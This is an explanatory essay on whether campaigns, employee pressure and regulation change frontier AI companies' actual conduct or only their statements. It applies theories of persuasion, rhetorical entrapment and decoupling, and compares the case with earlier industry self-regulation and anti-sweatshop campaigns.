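# Can civil society and regulatory norms change frontier AI developers' behaviour rather than only their public statements?

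## What would count as a change in conduct, and who is asking for it?

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since about 2018, campaign groups, employees, researchers and public officials have said these companies should test models before release, stay out of certain military work, protect children who talk to chatbots, and slow down. Few laws required any of this when the demands began. The demands rested on norms, which are shared standards of how an actor in a given role ought to behave, whether or not a law requires it.

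Companies have often responded to critics' demands, but it is hard to tell how much the responses matter. A company can respond with a sentence in a blog post, a written policy, a new committee, or a different decision about a model. Only a different decision meets the critics' demand. The other responses usually take less effort and time, and outsiders see them more easily, so anyone who counts responses will mostly count those. Scholars of international politics met the same difficulty decades ago. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink (1999) observed in *The Power of Human Rights* that scholars were increasingly interested in norms but that few had yet demonstrated what effect international norms had on domestic politics.

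### Who builds the models and who makes the demands

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and the five mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. This matters because a US state attorney general (the state's chief legal officer) supervises charities as well as suing companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021 and presented it from the start as a company built around safety. Google develops its Gemini models in its Google DeepMind division, and Meta develops its models inside a social-media business. Both companies have large advertising revenues that do not depend on selling AI. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok.

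Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and they have not settled on one. California Senate Bill 53 (2025), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year, and most of the heavier duties fall on this group. The California Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update these definitions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses five earlier definitions from just three measures: a US executive order, a California bill that the governor vetoed,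 and the EU's AI Act. The legal definition determines who owes a duty, but the ordinary-language one is usually enough for judging whether a company changed its behaviour.

On the other side stand civil society and regulators. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business: campaigns, charities, unions, professional bodies and research institutes. A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules for companies. These two headings leave some people out, and Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, offer a finer division, which they drew from 43 public disputes over AI systems of many kinds:

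- People whom a system has harmed, who complain or sue, usually after the event and over their own loss.
- Public-interest groups, which act for those people or for whole populations when the harm is too diffuse for any one person to bring a claim. They coordinate lawsuits, lobby regulators and run media campaigns.
- Workers and professionals, who often object before any harm has occurred, on grounds of ethics or the standards of their trade, through internal dissent, collective action and boycotts.
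- Regulators and oversight bodies, which investigate, enforce, and sometimes lend support to the other challengers.

Employees are hard to classify because they work inside the company they criticise. So are independent evaluators, the outside bodies that get access to a developer's models to test them or to check its safety practices. Unless the law gives an evaluator a right of access, it depends on the goodwill of a company it may have to criticise. Pi and colleagues found that a regulator, too, may end up pressing its demands from a weaker position than the company's, much as a campaign group does, when the law has gaps, the technology is opaque or the company is in another jurisdiction.

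A developer can follow a norm without a pure motive. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, argue that research should connect norms with rational calculation instead of setting the two against each other. If a developer gives testers access because it fears losing customers, its conduct has still changed. Whether a company responded is a separate question from why it might respond, which could be persuasion, embarrassment or fear of a penalty.

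### Four levels of response

Suppose a developer is eight weeks from releasing a new model. A coalition of research institutes demands that the developer let an outside team test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, give the team enough time and access to find problems, and hold the release until the results are in. The developer could respond at any of four levels.

1. Statement. The chief executive tells an interviewer that outside testing is essential and that the company fully supports it. The release plan stays as it was.
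2. Written policy. The company publishes a document in which it undertakes to seek outside testing for any model above a certain capability level. This is specific enough to break, though a good deal hangs on who decides that a model has reached the level, and on the word "seek".
3. Organisational structure. The company appoints a head of external testing and a safety committee. Somebody in the building now has the job of arranging tests. Whether that person can hold up a release is another question.
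4. Conduct. The outside team receives the model five weeks before the planned date and finds a serious weakness, and the company postpones the release until its engineers have fixed it.

Conduct is what a developer does: which models it trains, tests, releases, restricts or sells, and to whom. Policies and statements don't count, however detailed they are. Strictly speaking, neither does a published account of test results, which is evidence that the testing took place.

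The levels need not come in order. A company might quietly admit testers for years before it writes a policy, or keep the policy on its website long after the practice has lapsed. Scholars call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy or pledge and carries on as before. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), describe growing pressure on organisations to match their practices to their policies on a widening range of subjects. But a company can follow its policy fully and still not achieve the policy's purpose, and organisation scholars now call that gap decoupling too. In the example, the developer might give the testers two days with the model after fixing the launch date. That would be a real change in conduct, since nobody outside the company had tested the model before, but it would do very little about biological weapons.

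Outcomes can also be sorted by how far they reach. Pi and colleagues distinguish relief for an individual, repair or withdrawal of one system, reform of policies and practices beyond that system, and outcomes that are symbolic or unresolved. They call the far-reaching kind "structural", whether or not a company has set up a committee. A far-reaching outcome isn't necessarily a deep one. A promise covering every future model may change nothing the company does, whereas postponing a single release is a real change, though a narrow one. The disputes that Pi and colleagues studied did not reliably progress from small remedies to large ones. In some, a company changed its service before anyone who had sued over it received a remedy.

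### Five tests

To judge a response, it helps to put the same questions to it each time:

1. Did the change cost the company anything?
2. Can outsiders verify it?
3. Did it come after the demand, and in the form demanded?
4. Would it have happened anyway?
5. Did it last once attention moved on?

The questions about cost, verification and durability mostly concern whether conduct changed. The questions about timing and whether the developer would have acted anyway concern whether the pressure contributed to the change.

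By changing its conduct, a company can lose money, time, a contract, or the chance to sell a capability. These losses matter because Pi and colleagues found that institutions weighed what they would lose by giving way against what they would lose by resisting, and that this could matter as much as the seriousness of the complaint, or more. Institutions could move fairly quickly when they had an alternative that involved little loss. Such a change may still do a lot of good, but we can learn little from it about the strength of the norm, because a company with almost nothing to lose needs very little pushing. If the developer in the example had a five-week gap in its schedule anyway, it lost almost nothing by admitting testers, whereas postponing the launch after they found a weakness would mean a greater loss.

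Changes in conduct are hard to verify because the company holds most of the evidence. California's law helps somewhat by requiring a large frontier developer that releases a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A summary would show that outside evaluators were involved, but it could easily leave out how long they had and what the company would not let them try. Scholars who measure compliance face the same limit. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on public information, so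 a company earns no credit for good work it never disclosed.

In the question about timing and form, form deserves more attention than it gets. The coalition asked for outside testers, adequate access for them, and a release that waits for the result. A company that grants only the first two has met part of the demand, but it will probably announce that it has agreed to outside testing. Pi and colleagues list several such partial answers under "strategic concession and delay", including exceptions for individual complainants, long postponement of agreed reforms, and minor adjustments that leave the system largely as it was. Comparing the response with the demand item by item catches most of these.

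The hardest of the five questions to answer is whether the change would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done had the coalition stayed silent. The best substitutes are a plan dated before the demand, or a similar company that faced no demand. Even a good comparison company is rarely unaffected, because the industry is so small that developers hear about campaigns against each other.

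The invented company's next model is a better test of whether the change lasts than this one. Pi and colleagues describe the gains in their cases as often partial or reversible. Some institutions put off changes that a court had ordered or that they had agreed to, and some abandoned systems reappeared elsewhere. They advise challengers to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs its own monitoring and pressure, rather than assume it will follow from winning. Any verdict reached in the month of the announcement is therefore provisional.

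### Why credit is hard to assign

Suppose the developer postpones its release. The company will say that it has always put safety first, and the coalition will tell its donors that the campaign worked. But in the same two months, a rival's model made headlines with a dangerous answer, a large customer asked for an outside test report before it would sign, and a group of parents filed a lawsuit over a different product. Any of these might have caused the delay without the coalition, though the coalition may have helped bring them about. Perhaps its researchers took the rival's dangerous answer to the newspapers, and perhaps the customer's lawyers copied their request from the coalition's open letter.

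Political scientists who study lobbying have long worked on this problem. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) quotes an earlier survey on why testimony is unreliable: groups claim impact, and decision-makers make "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". A group may also exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or understate it to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. A company has similar reasons to distort its account in either direction, since admitting that pressure worked invites more of it, but blaming a regulator makes an unpopular restriction easier to explain.

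Andresen and Gulbrandsen, in a chapter on environmental groups and climate compliance, note that studies have often confused a group's influence with its access, activities or resources. In those terms, a meeting with the chief executive is access, and an open letter with thousands of signatures is activity. Under the stricter standard in Betsill and Corell's *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001), a group has influence when it intentionally passes on information that alters a negotiator's behaviour, and the change in behaviour is the harder part to show.

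Dür reviews three ways of showing influence, all of which can be applied to AI companies but have the same faults there. Researchers can use documents, press reports and interviews to reconstruct each step from demand to decision. This is the most convincing method when the record is complete, but if the decisive conversation was private, the researcher finds a gap and may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Researchers can also ask participants and observers who had influence, which is simple but measures perceptions. In European trade policy, Dür reports, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain that the other side has the power. Finally, researchers can compare the outcome with what each group wanted. But a group that got its wish might have got it anyway, particularly if public opinion was already on its side, and a group that lost may have prevented something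 worse.

The five tests can miss changes that developers make before anyone demands them. Decision-makers sometimes give way in advance to avoid a confrontation they can see coming. A developer might drop a product at the planning stage because its managers expect an outcry. A test that looks for a change after a demand will record nothing, even though the norm has been about as effective as a norm can be. The public record also favours loud disputes, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge of their own sources, so it will not show cases where an engineer quietly talks a manager out of a bad idea.

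Dür concludes that researchers should not exaggerate the difficulty and that combining methods can reduce it, which seems right. In the invented case, the argument that the coalition mattered would be strong if outsiders had an internal schedule from before the demand showing a fixed launch date, minutes in which managers discuss the coalition's letter, and a comparable rival that nobody petitioned and that released on time. Outsiders seldom get all of that. If they know only the order of events, they can say that the delay followed the campaign, but not that the campaign caused it.

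### What a change of words can still do

Public statements still matter, because people can base later claims on them. Before the chief executive's interview, the coalition had to argue that outside testing was a good idea. Now it only has to argue that the company is departing from its own position, which is a shorter argument and a more embarrassing one for the company to lose. Employees can quote the interview in internal meetings, and journalists can ask about it at the next launch.

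Sometimes the later claim is a legal one. California's law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore be penalised over statements that once carried no penalty.

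Words can also work in the company's favour. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI's public language, draws on earlier scholarship to argue that an organisation's vocabulary helps to define the problem, the acceptable solutions and the limits of "responsible development". Some of that scholarship holds that corporate language turns responsibility into a process for managers to run rather than a moral limit on what the company may do. The invented chief executive could say that the company supports "testing by qualified experts under appropriate conditions". The coalition can use that sentence, but it will also spend the next year arguing about who is qualified and which conditions are appropriate, and the discussion may no longer include its original demand that the release wait for the result.

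## How could an argument from a norm move a company?

In the earlier example, a developer is eight weeks from a launch, and a coalition wants outsiders to test the model for biological-weapon risks first. The coalition cannot fine the company and owns no shares in it, but it can argue that responsible developers let outsiders test before release, so this developer should too. Scholars have described several ways such an argument could lead a company to postpone a launch, and one in which the company adopts a new policy but leaves the launch unchanged. The differences between these routes matter because a company that acts out of fear may do the same thing as a persuaded one this month but something different next year.

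### Changing the company's mind

The political scientist Thomas Risse described the most direct route in *Let's Argue!* (2000), an article about diplomacy later reprinted in his *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*. He says actors can decide what to do by calculating which option best serves their existing interests, by following the rule that fits their role, or by arguing. In the sense Risse takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people who argue give reasons, listen to reasons, and are prepared to change what they want. They make claims about the facts, about what is right, and about their own sincerity, all of which the other side may challenge. The developer could ask the coalition whether the model adds anything to a textbook, whether the risk is the company's responsibility, and whether a competitor is paying for the campaign.

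Habermas sets demanding conditions for this. The participants must be able to see the matter from each other's point of view, share enough background to appeal to the same experiences and standards, and treat each other as equals, with nobody using power to settle the question. Risse does not expect world politics to meet them all, so he relaxes them. He thinks unequal access to the discussion is tolerable as long as rank does not determine what counts as a good argument. Persuasion is more likely when the participants are unsure of their own interests or know little about the situation, when shared institutions already give them common ground, and when they meet informally and without hierarchy. Even in one of his own examples, the talks that ended with a united Germany inside NATO, he finds persuasion mixed with ordinary bargaining.

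A frontier developer meets perhaps half of these conditions. Its managers do not know exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they share training and vocabulary with many of the researchers who criticise them. But the company decides who takes part in the discussion, what they see and when it ends.

If persuasion worked, the developer would give the testers as much time as the tests required, even for models nobody outside the company had heard of, and would keep doing so after the coalition had disbanded. Persuasion needs little involvement from the wider public, since two people can persuade each other in an office. But Risse thinks publicity helps in one way, because speakers can hardly defend themselves in public on purely selfish grounds. Even profit-seeking multinationals therefore have to appeal to some common good, and critics can then check what the company does against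 it.

As evidence, Risse would look for managers who make the same case to every audience, answer objections without appealing to their rank, and explain themselves or apologise when critics accuse them of a breach. He also looks for weaker parties getting their way, and for changes that go against the interests of whoever made them.

### Can anyone tell persuasion from strategic talk?

A manager whom the coalition has convinced may say exactly the same words as one who is only pretending. In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), the political scientists Krebs and Jackson think this is reason enough to build explanations without persuasion, because a researcher would have to know what people believe and has only what they say. Deitelhoff and Müller were more sympathetic to the idea of persuasion but met much the same difficulty in *Theoretical Paradise – Empirically Lost?* (2005),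 which came out of attempts to find Habermas's kind of arguing in real negotiations.

Müller had already reported the problem in a conference paper, *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (Ulbert, Risse and Müller 2004). The three researchers had at first assumed that real argument required negotiators who were seeking the truth, but they could not establish with any certainty what the negotiators were seeking. They also could not separate arguing from bargaining, because people who were bargaining constantly gave reasons and hardly anyone argued without also bargaining.

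Hanrieder (2011) takes the objection further in *The false promise of the better argument*. If nobody can observe persuasion, she argues, scholars who claim to have found it are relying on their own opinion of which argument was better. This is a risk in research on AI, where a researcher who favours outside testing will be inclined to say that a developer who adopts it was persuaded by good arguments and that one who refuses is motivated by money.

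Ulbert and her colleagues reply that researchers should stop asking about motives and study the setting, the audience and the effects. They found that even negotiators with purely strategic aims had to answer the other side's points if they wanted to influence the talks, because repeating a fixed position achieved little beyond obstruction. In several cases the more powerful party moved towards the weaker one's position. They suggest comparing what each party wanted at the start with what it accepted at the end, and checking whether other explanations fail. They also suggest comparing the reasons the parties give for the result, since identical reasons point to a real consensus and different ones to a compromise. If the coalition says the launch was delayed because testers found a hazard, but the company tells its investors that the cause was a chip shortage, the coalition probably did not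 persuade the company.

These signs are useful but weaker than they look. Parties may give identical reasons out of tact. An outsider can't say that a company acted against its interests without knowing what those interests were, and the company knows them best. Ulbert and colleagues also did not examine whether the parties carried out their agreements, so their evidence is more about positions and agreements than conduct.

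The sceptics are mostly right about motives, but their objection matters less for a question about conduct, because persuasion and pressure predict different behaviour once the pressure ends. If a company merely feared exposure, we would expect it to relax its practices when nobody is checking. This test takes time and is imperfect, since a contract or habit can also keep a practice going.

### Holding the company to its own words

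Rhetorical entrapment means being held to a norm one has publicly endorsed, because openly abandoning it would be too damaging. This can happen to a company that doesn't believe in the norm. The classic study, Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001), examines why the European Union agreed to admit the formerly communist countries to its east when most of its members expected to lose by it.

In the early 1990s only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early commitment to enlargement. Poorer members feared for their subsidies, because estimates of how much the newcomers would add to the budget under existing policies ranged from a fifth to two-thirds. The applicants had little bargaining power. Trade with the Union made up some 40 to 65 per cent of most applicants' trade, while trade with them averaged no more than 5 per cent of the members' external trade.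 At first, much as one would expect from those figures, the applicants got only association agreements, which opened some markets but protected the members' farmers and steelmakers and did not promise membership. Yet in June 1993 the members agreed that the associated countries would join, and in March 1998 they opened negotiations with five of them.

Schimmelfennig explains the change by the members' own past statements. Since the 1950s the Community had presented itself as a home for all of Europe's free peoples. During the Cold War the offer required nothing of the members, because the countries concerned could not take it up. After 1989 they could, and they quoted the treaties and speeches back at the members. Governments that disliked enlargement could not openly oppose it without damaging their standing as members of a community of liberal democracies. They stopped opposing the principle,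 though they still stalled and haggled over terms, and in Schimmelfennig's account their interests never changed.

By the same logic, a chief executive who has called outside testing essential will say that the company already does it, rather than call it unnecessary, and will argue over how many weeks the testers get. The company will comply slowly and grudgingly, doing close to the minimum it can defend. He could also try one of the evasions Schimmelfennig lists: playing the norm down, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies to this case, or bringing up a competing norm. These work less well when the original standard was clear and consistent. "We will give outside testers four weeks before every release" would constrain a company much more than "we believe in responsible development".

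To show entrapment, a researcher would look for a public pledge, critics who cite it, and objections that shift from whether to test to how to test. The best evidence would be managers who still oppose the tests in private after they stop opposing them in public. Schimmelfennig admits that his main indicator is opponents' silence and that he has no direct evidence of what politicians were thinking. Opponents may also have gone silent because they received something in exchange, although he finds no sign of compensation large enough to explain it.

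His case depended on an audience of fellow members, not on popular enthusiasm. Only two applicants, Hungary and Poland, had the support of more than half of those polled in the member states, and no government risked losing an election by opposing enlargement. This is encouraging for campaigners on obscure subjects, but it means that entrapment depends on that audience continuing to care. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, still find strong support for the theory, but say that its limits need restating now that such issues have become more politicised and non-liberal movements compete with the old consensus. A company can similarly escape entrapment if it finds a second audience that approves of it breaking its word to the first.

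### Leaving the company without an answer

Entrapment requires that the company has already said something. Krebs and Jackson's model requires neither a prior statement nor persuasion. In their model, a claimant describes a situation to a listening public and makes a demand that follows from the description. The opponent can dispute the description, or accept it and dispute the demand. If it has no reply that the public would accept, it has to give in, whatever it privately thinks. Krebs and Jackson call this rhetorical coercion and illustrate it with the campaign of Israel's Druze minority for equal treatment as citizens. Druze men served in the army, which made their claim hard to refuse in a country that ties citizenship closely to military service.

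The coalition might say that companies in other dangerous industries let outsiders inspect their products, and that a model which could help with a biological weapon belongs in the same class. The developer could answer that testers might leak the dangerous details, that foreign rivals won't wait, or that a government institute has already examined the model. If the public finds one of these answers reasonable, the company can go ahead, even if an expert would have found the coalition's case stronger. If the public finds none of them reasonable, the theory predicts that the company will concede in the terms the coalition set.

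Evidence that the company had no acceptable answer has to come from something other than the fact that it gave in, or the theory would be impossible to refute. A better case would show that the company tried one reply after another and dropped each as it failed, and would use earlier disputes to establish which excuses this public accepts.

This route depends on the public more than any other does. People have to be paying attention and share the standard the claimant appeals to, and the company has to need something from them. If the public is indifferent, almost any reply from the company will be enough, so it matters a lot how far AI norms rest on public opinion.

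### From denial to habit

So far each route has been a single episode. Risse and Sikkink put calculation, argument and habit into one sequence in the opening chapter of *The Power of Human Rights*, a book that follows eleven countries whose governments abused their citizens. Their "spiral model" starts with critics who are too weak to move their own government. They pass information to allies abroad, who lobby foreign governments and international bodies, and these press the offending government from outside. The pressure comes in repeated rounds, and the government's response passes through five phases:

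1. Repression, while outsiders know little about what is happening.
2. Denial. The government rejects the norm, or says that its conduct is nobody else's business.
3. Tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners to get foreign aid flowing again.
4. Acceptance of the norm as binding, in law and in official argument.
5. Conduct that follows the norm as a matter of routine.

Risse and Sikkink count denial as a kind of progress, because a government that wasn't worried about its reputation would not bother to deny anything. They treat the concessions as the turning point. A government that adopts the language of human rights for show gives its opponents that language to use, and has to justify itself further when they do. Some officials may come to believe what they keep saying in public. Later, the norm is built into laws and procedures, and people follow it much as drivers stop at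 a red light, without thinking about its moral basis. Finnemore and Sikkink also hold that different motives dominate at different stages of a norm's development.

For an AI company, the weak critics might be employees who cannot stop a launch. They talk to outside researchers, who talk to customers and officials, who then press the company. At first the company says that its testing is an internal matter. Then it gives a friendly institute two days to test the model. If the spiral continues, the company writes outside testing into its policy and defends the policy to investors as well as critics. Eventually the release managers book testers as routinely as computing time. A sign that the norm is taking hold is that the dispute shifts from whether the norm applies at all to whether a particular release broke it.

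Progress through the phases is not guaranteed. Kenya's government went back to repression in the early 1990s when outside pressure eased. Progress can also require a new leader. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos made concessions for tactical reasons, and sincere commitment came only with a new government under Corazon Aquino. An AI company might likewise reach the later phases only under a new chief executive, and the next one could undo that progress. Because the model allows for stalling and relapse, a first concession is poor evidence that a company will reach the later phases. The allies have to keep pushing through the concession phase, just when a wider public is likely to conclude that the matter is settled.

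### Adopting the policy and leaving the work alone

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation might never get past adopting a policy. Organisations need the people around them to see them as legitimate, because legitimacy brings money, staff and permission to operate. So they adopt the offices, plans and procedures that a legitimate organisation is expected to have. These often get in the way of the daily work, and organisations usually respond by keeping the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They keep their goals vague, avoid close inspection, and rely on everyone assuming that everyone else is acting in good faith. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. The invented company's head of external testing may be sincere and still learn about launches from the newspaper.

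If a company decouples its policy from its practice, we would expect it to publish an impressive safety policy and create a new safety post, but keep releasing models on the same schedule as before. An outsider could check whether the new office has ever delayed a launch, and whether it sees a model before or after managers set the release date. Decoupling is common when the public cares that a company has a safety policy but can't check whether the company follows it, or doesn't want to.

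### When do empty words pay?

A simple inequality brings these routes together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let K be the cost to the company of changing its conduct, q the chance that outsiders discover a gap between its words and its deeds, and P the loss it suffers if they do. A company that cares only about these costs will prefer words without deeds when

qP < K

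Suppose that admitting the testers and waiting for their results would cost a company 100, in any unit of money, and that being caught ignoring its policy would cost it 400 in lost customers, staff and goodwill. If the chance of being caught, q, is 0.1, the expected loss is 40, so the company saves 60 by issuing the policy and ignoring it. If q rises to 0.3, the expected loss is 120 and testing is cheaper. The two costs are equal at q = 0.25.

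| Situation | q | P | qP | K | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 100 | Words without deeds |
| Discovery is likelier | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 100 | Changed conduct |
| Discovery hurts more | 0.1 | 1,200 | 120 | 100 | Changed conduct |
| Rivals must do the same | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 30 | Changed conduct |

Outsiders can influence all three terms. Independent evaluators, journalists and protected whistleblowers raise q. Customers who would leave, and laws that penalise false statements, raise P. The last row assumes that 70 of the original 100 was business lost to rivals who launched first. A rule that made every developer wait would remove that part of the cost, so even a small chance of discovery would be enough.

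The inequality leaves out a third choice, withdrawing the pledge. Suppose that q is 0.3 and that openly withdrawing would cost the company 60. Keeping the pledge without doing real tests costs 120 and doing them costs 100, so the company will withdraw. Closer scrutiny has then made it more honest but no safer. Entrapment works only if withdrawing also costs more than real tests, and campaigners who concentrate on catching broken promises may discourage companies from making any.

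Persuasion changes the calculation by changing what the company wants. If its managers come to value a safer release for its own sake, and would give up 120 to have one, the tests leave them 20 better off in their own view. They would run the tests even if q were zero, whereas the other routes depend on someone continuing to watch.

### What is different about companies?

Apart from Meyer and Rowan, these scholars mostly explained the behaviour of states and political movements. Companies differ from both in several ways that matter here, and studies of earlier corporate campaigns can test how far the theories apply to them.

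The European Union had a treaty, a list of members and written conditions for joining, so its members knew whose opinion counted and by what standard. AI developers don't belong to an organisation like that. They care about their standing with the researchers they hope to hire, investors, large customers and governments. These groups want different things, so a company that disappoints one may please another.

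Companies also have an excuse that governments lack. A chief executive who breaks a promise can say that waiting would have handed the market to a less careful rival, and many listeners will think that a fair point. Competition therefore makes it harder for a company to change its conduct and gives it a respectable reason not to. But a company is smaller than a state and is run by a few people, so persuading one of them may change a decision within days. A boardroom dispute or a sale can reverse that decision just as fast.

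The largest difference between Schimmelfennig's case and a company's is the law. Schimmelfennig had to explain why governments kept to a norm that no authority could force on them. Governments can sue a company, fine it or pass a statute, and its managers know this when they answer a campaign. A concession that looks like a response to shame may therefore be an attempt to keep legislators from getting involved. Telling the two motives apart would require comparing what companies do when legal action is a real prospect with what they do when it is not.

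## What did earlier campaigns against companies achieve?

The American chemical industry made safety promises decades before AI companies did. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices.

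The codes required members to keep reducing their waste but set no target for how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but it expelled nobody for that reason in the programme's first decade. Members should have cleaned up faster than other companies if shame among peers and the spread of new norms are enough to change conduct, but not if companies tend to adopt a policy and carry on as before.

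### Did the promise reduce pollution?

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the two groups using emissions reports that US law required from individual plants. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they include three years before the programme took effect. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, which made a pound of arsenic count 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and product line would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant on the difference:

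relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers, and a company improved if its average score fell from one year to the next.

The companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. The difference in improvement was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in yearly improvement. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, a method that estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that membership slowed it.

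After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. A study of members alone would have missed this difference and found only that their plants became cleaner after they made the promise, since toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards the companies that had not joined. They also describe membership as a smoke screen, because it makes the companies that join harder to tell apart.

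Their models explain little of the variation between companies, since emissions tend to fall in jumps when a plant installs new equipment. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made members look dirtier at the start. The codes also covered more than toxic releases, so members may have done better on accidents or customer safety.

### Who was watching?

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a similar nuclear power industry body, which other scholars credit with reducing the risk of accidents. That body also relied mainly on peer pressure, but it twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who could be officials, independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups.

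Short and Toffel (2010) later examined outside scrutiny more directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They followed a sample of US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones carried out their commitments to regulate themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, which is discouraging because their promises matter most.

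Sites followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is more surprising than the effect of inspections, which fits the earlier inequality because inspections raise q, the chance that outsiders discover a gap between words and deeds. A threat should also help, by raising the expected loss. Short and Toffel's explanation is that enforcement can either support or undermine a company's own motivation to comply. But regulators don't threaten companies at random, and a company that promises only when threatened may have been less willing all along.

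None of this makes punishment unnecessary. Short and Toffel say that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* quotes another scholar, Salzman, who says a large body of evidence shows that tough penalties improve compliance. In the same article, Short says that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". This plausibly extends the finding, though campaigners, unlike inspectors, usually can't enter a plant.

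The pollution study itself put pressure on the industry. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal government report that credits his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. When The Duke Chronicle covered the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. This was a real organisational change, but the verification described in the reply applied to security, while the criticism had been about pollution.

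### What happens when campaigners pick a target?

Responsible Care was a response to a general loss of trust. Boycotts and anti-sweatshop campaigns, which make specific demands of named companies, have a better record of changing conduct.

Brayden King (not the King of the pollution study) examined boycotts of US companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew heavy press coverage and when their reputation was already declining. So a boycott may work even if few people change what they buy, as long as managers worry about the company's reputation. His cases came from newspapers, so they leave out boycotts the press didn't cover, and a reported concession is closer to a statement than to evidence of what the company did afterwards.

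The better evidence on conduct comes from Indonesia, where campaigners in the 1990s accused Nike, Adidas and Reebok of selling shoes and clothes made by badly paid workers. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse, in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), used the government's survey of factories to compare wage growth in the plants that campaigners targeted with growth in other plants, accounting for rises in the minimum wage. Real wages grew much faster in the targeted plants. Harrison and Scorse found no significant loss of jobs overall, but profits and investment fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close. The study measures wages rather than codes of conduct, and its comparison group comes close to showing whether the change would have happened anyway. It does not show whether the brands were persuaded or embarrassed.

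Campaigners in Bangladesh went further and obtained a contract. Before 2013 they had asked clothing brands to sign a binding agreement on factory safety, but an early version needed four brands to take effect and only PVH and Tchibo had signed. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks dozens of brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. The brands had to ensure that suppliers could afford the repairs and stop buying from any that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2016 they brought claims against two, both of which settled.

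The campaigners had the right demand ready, but most of the companies that signed did so only after a disaster. Even then, Walmart and Gap refused to sign and joined a separate programme with weaker obligations. The companies that signed remained bound even if they later changed their minds, because the unions could enforce the promise without having to win the public argument again.

### Forty-three disputes over AI systems

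The nearest equivalent for AI is the 2026 study by Pi and colleagues, who collected disputes from the AI Incident Database, two earlier academic reviews and the press. They searched the database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", which returned 296 results. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates from all three sources. They kept a case only if an identifiable challenger had made a specific demand of an identifiable target and acted on it, which excluded manifestos and scholarly criticism. They stopped at 43 cases, when further cases added nothing new to their categories.

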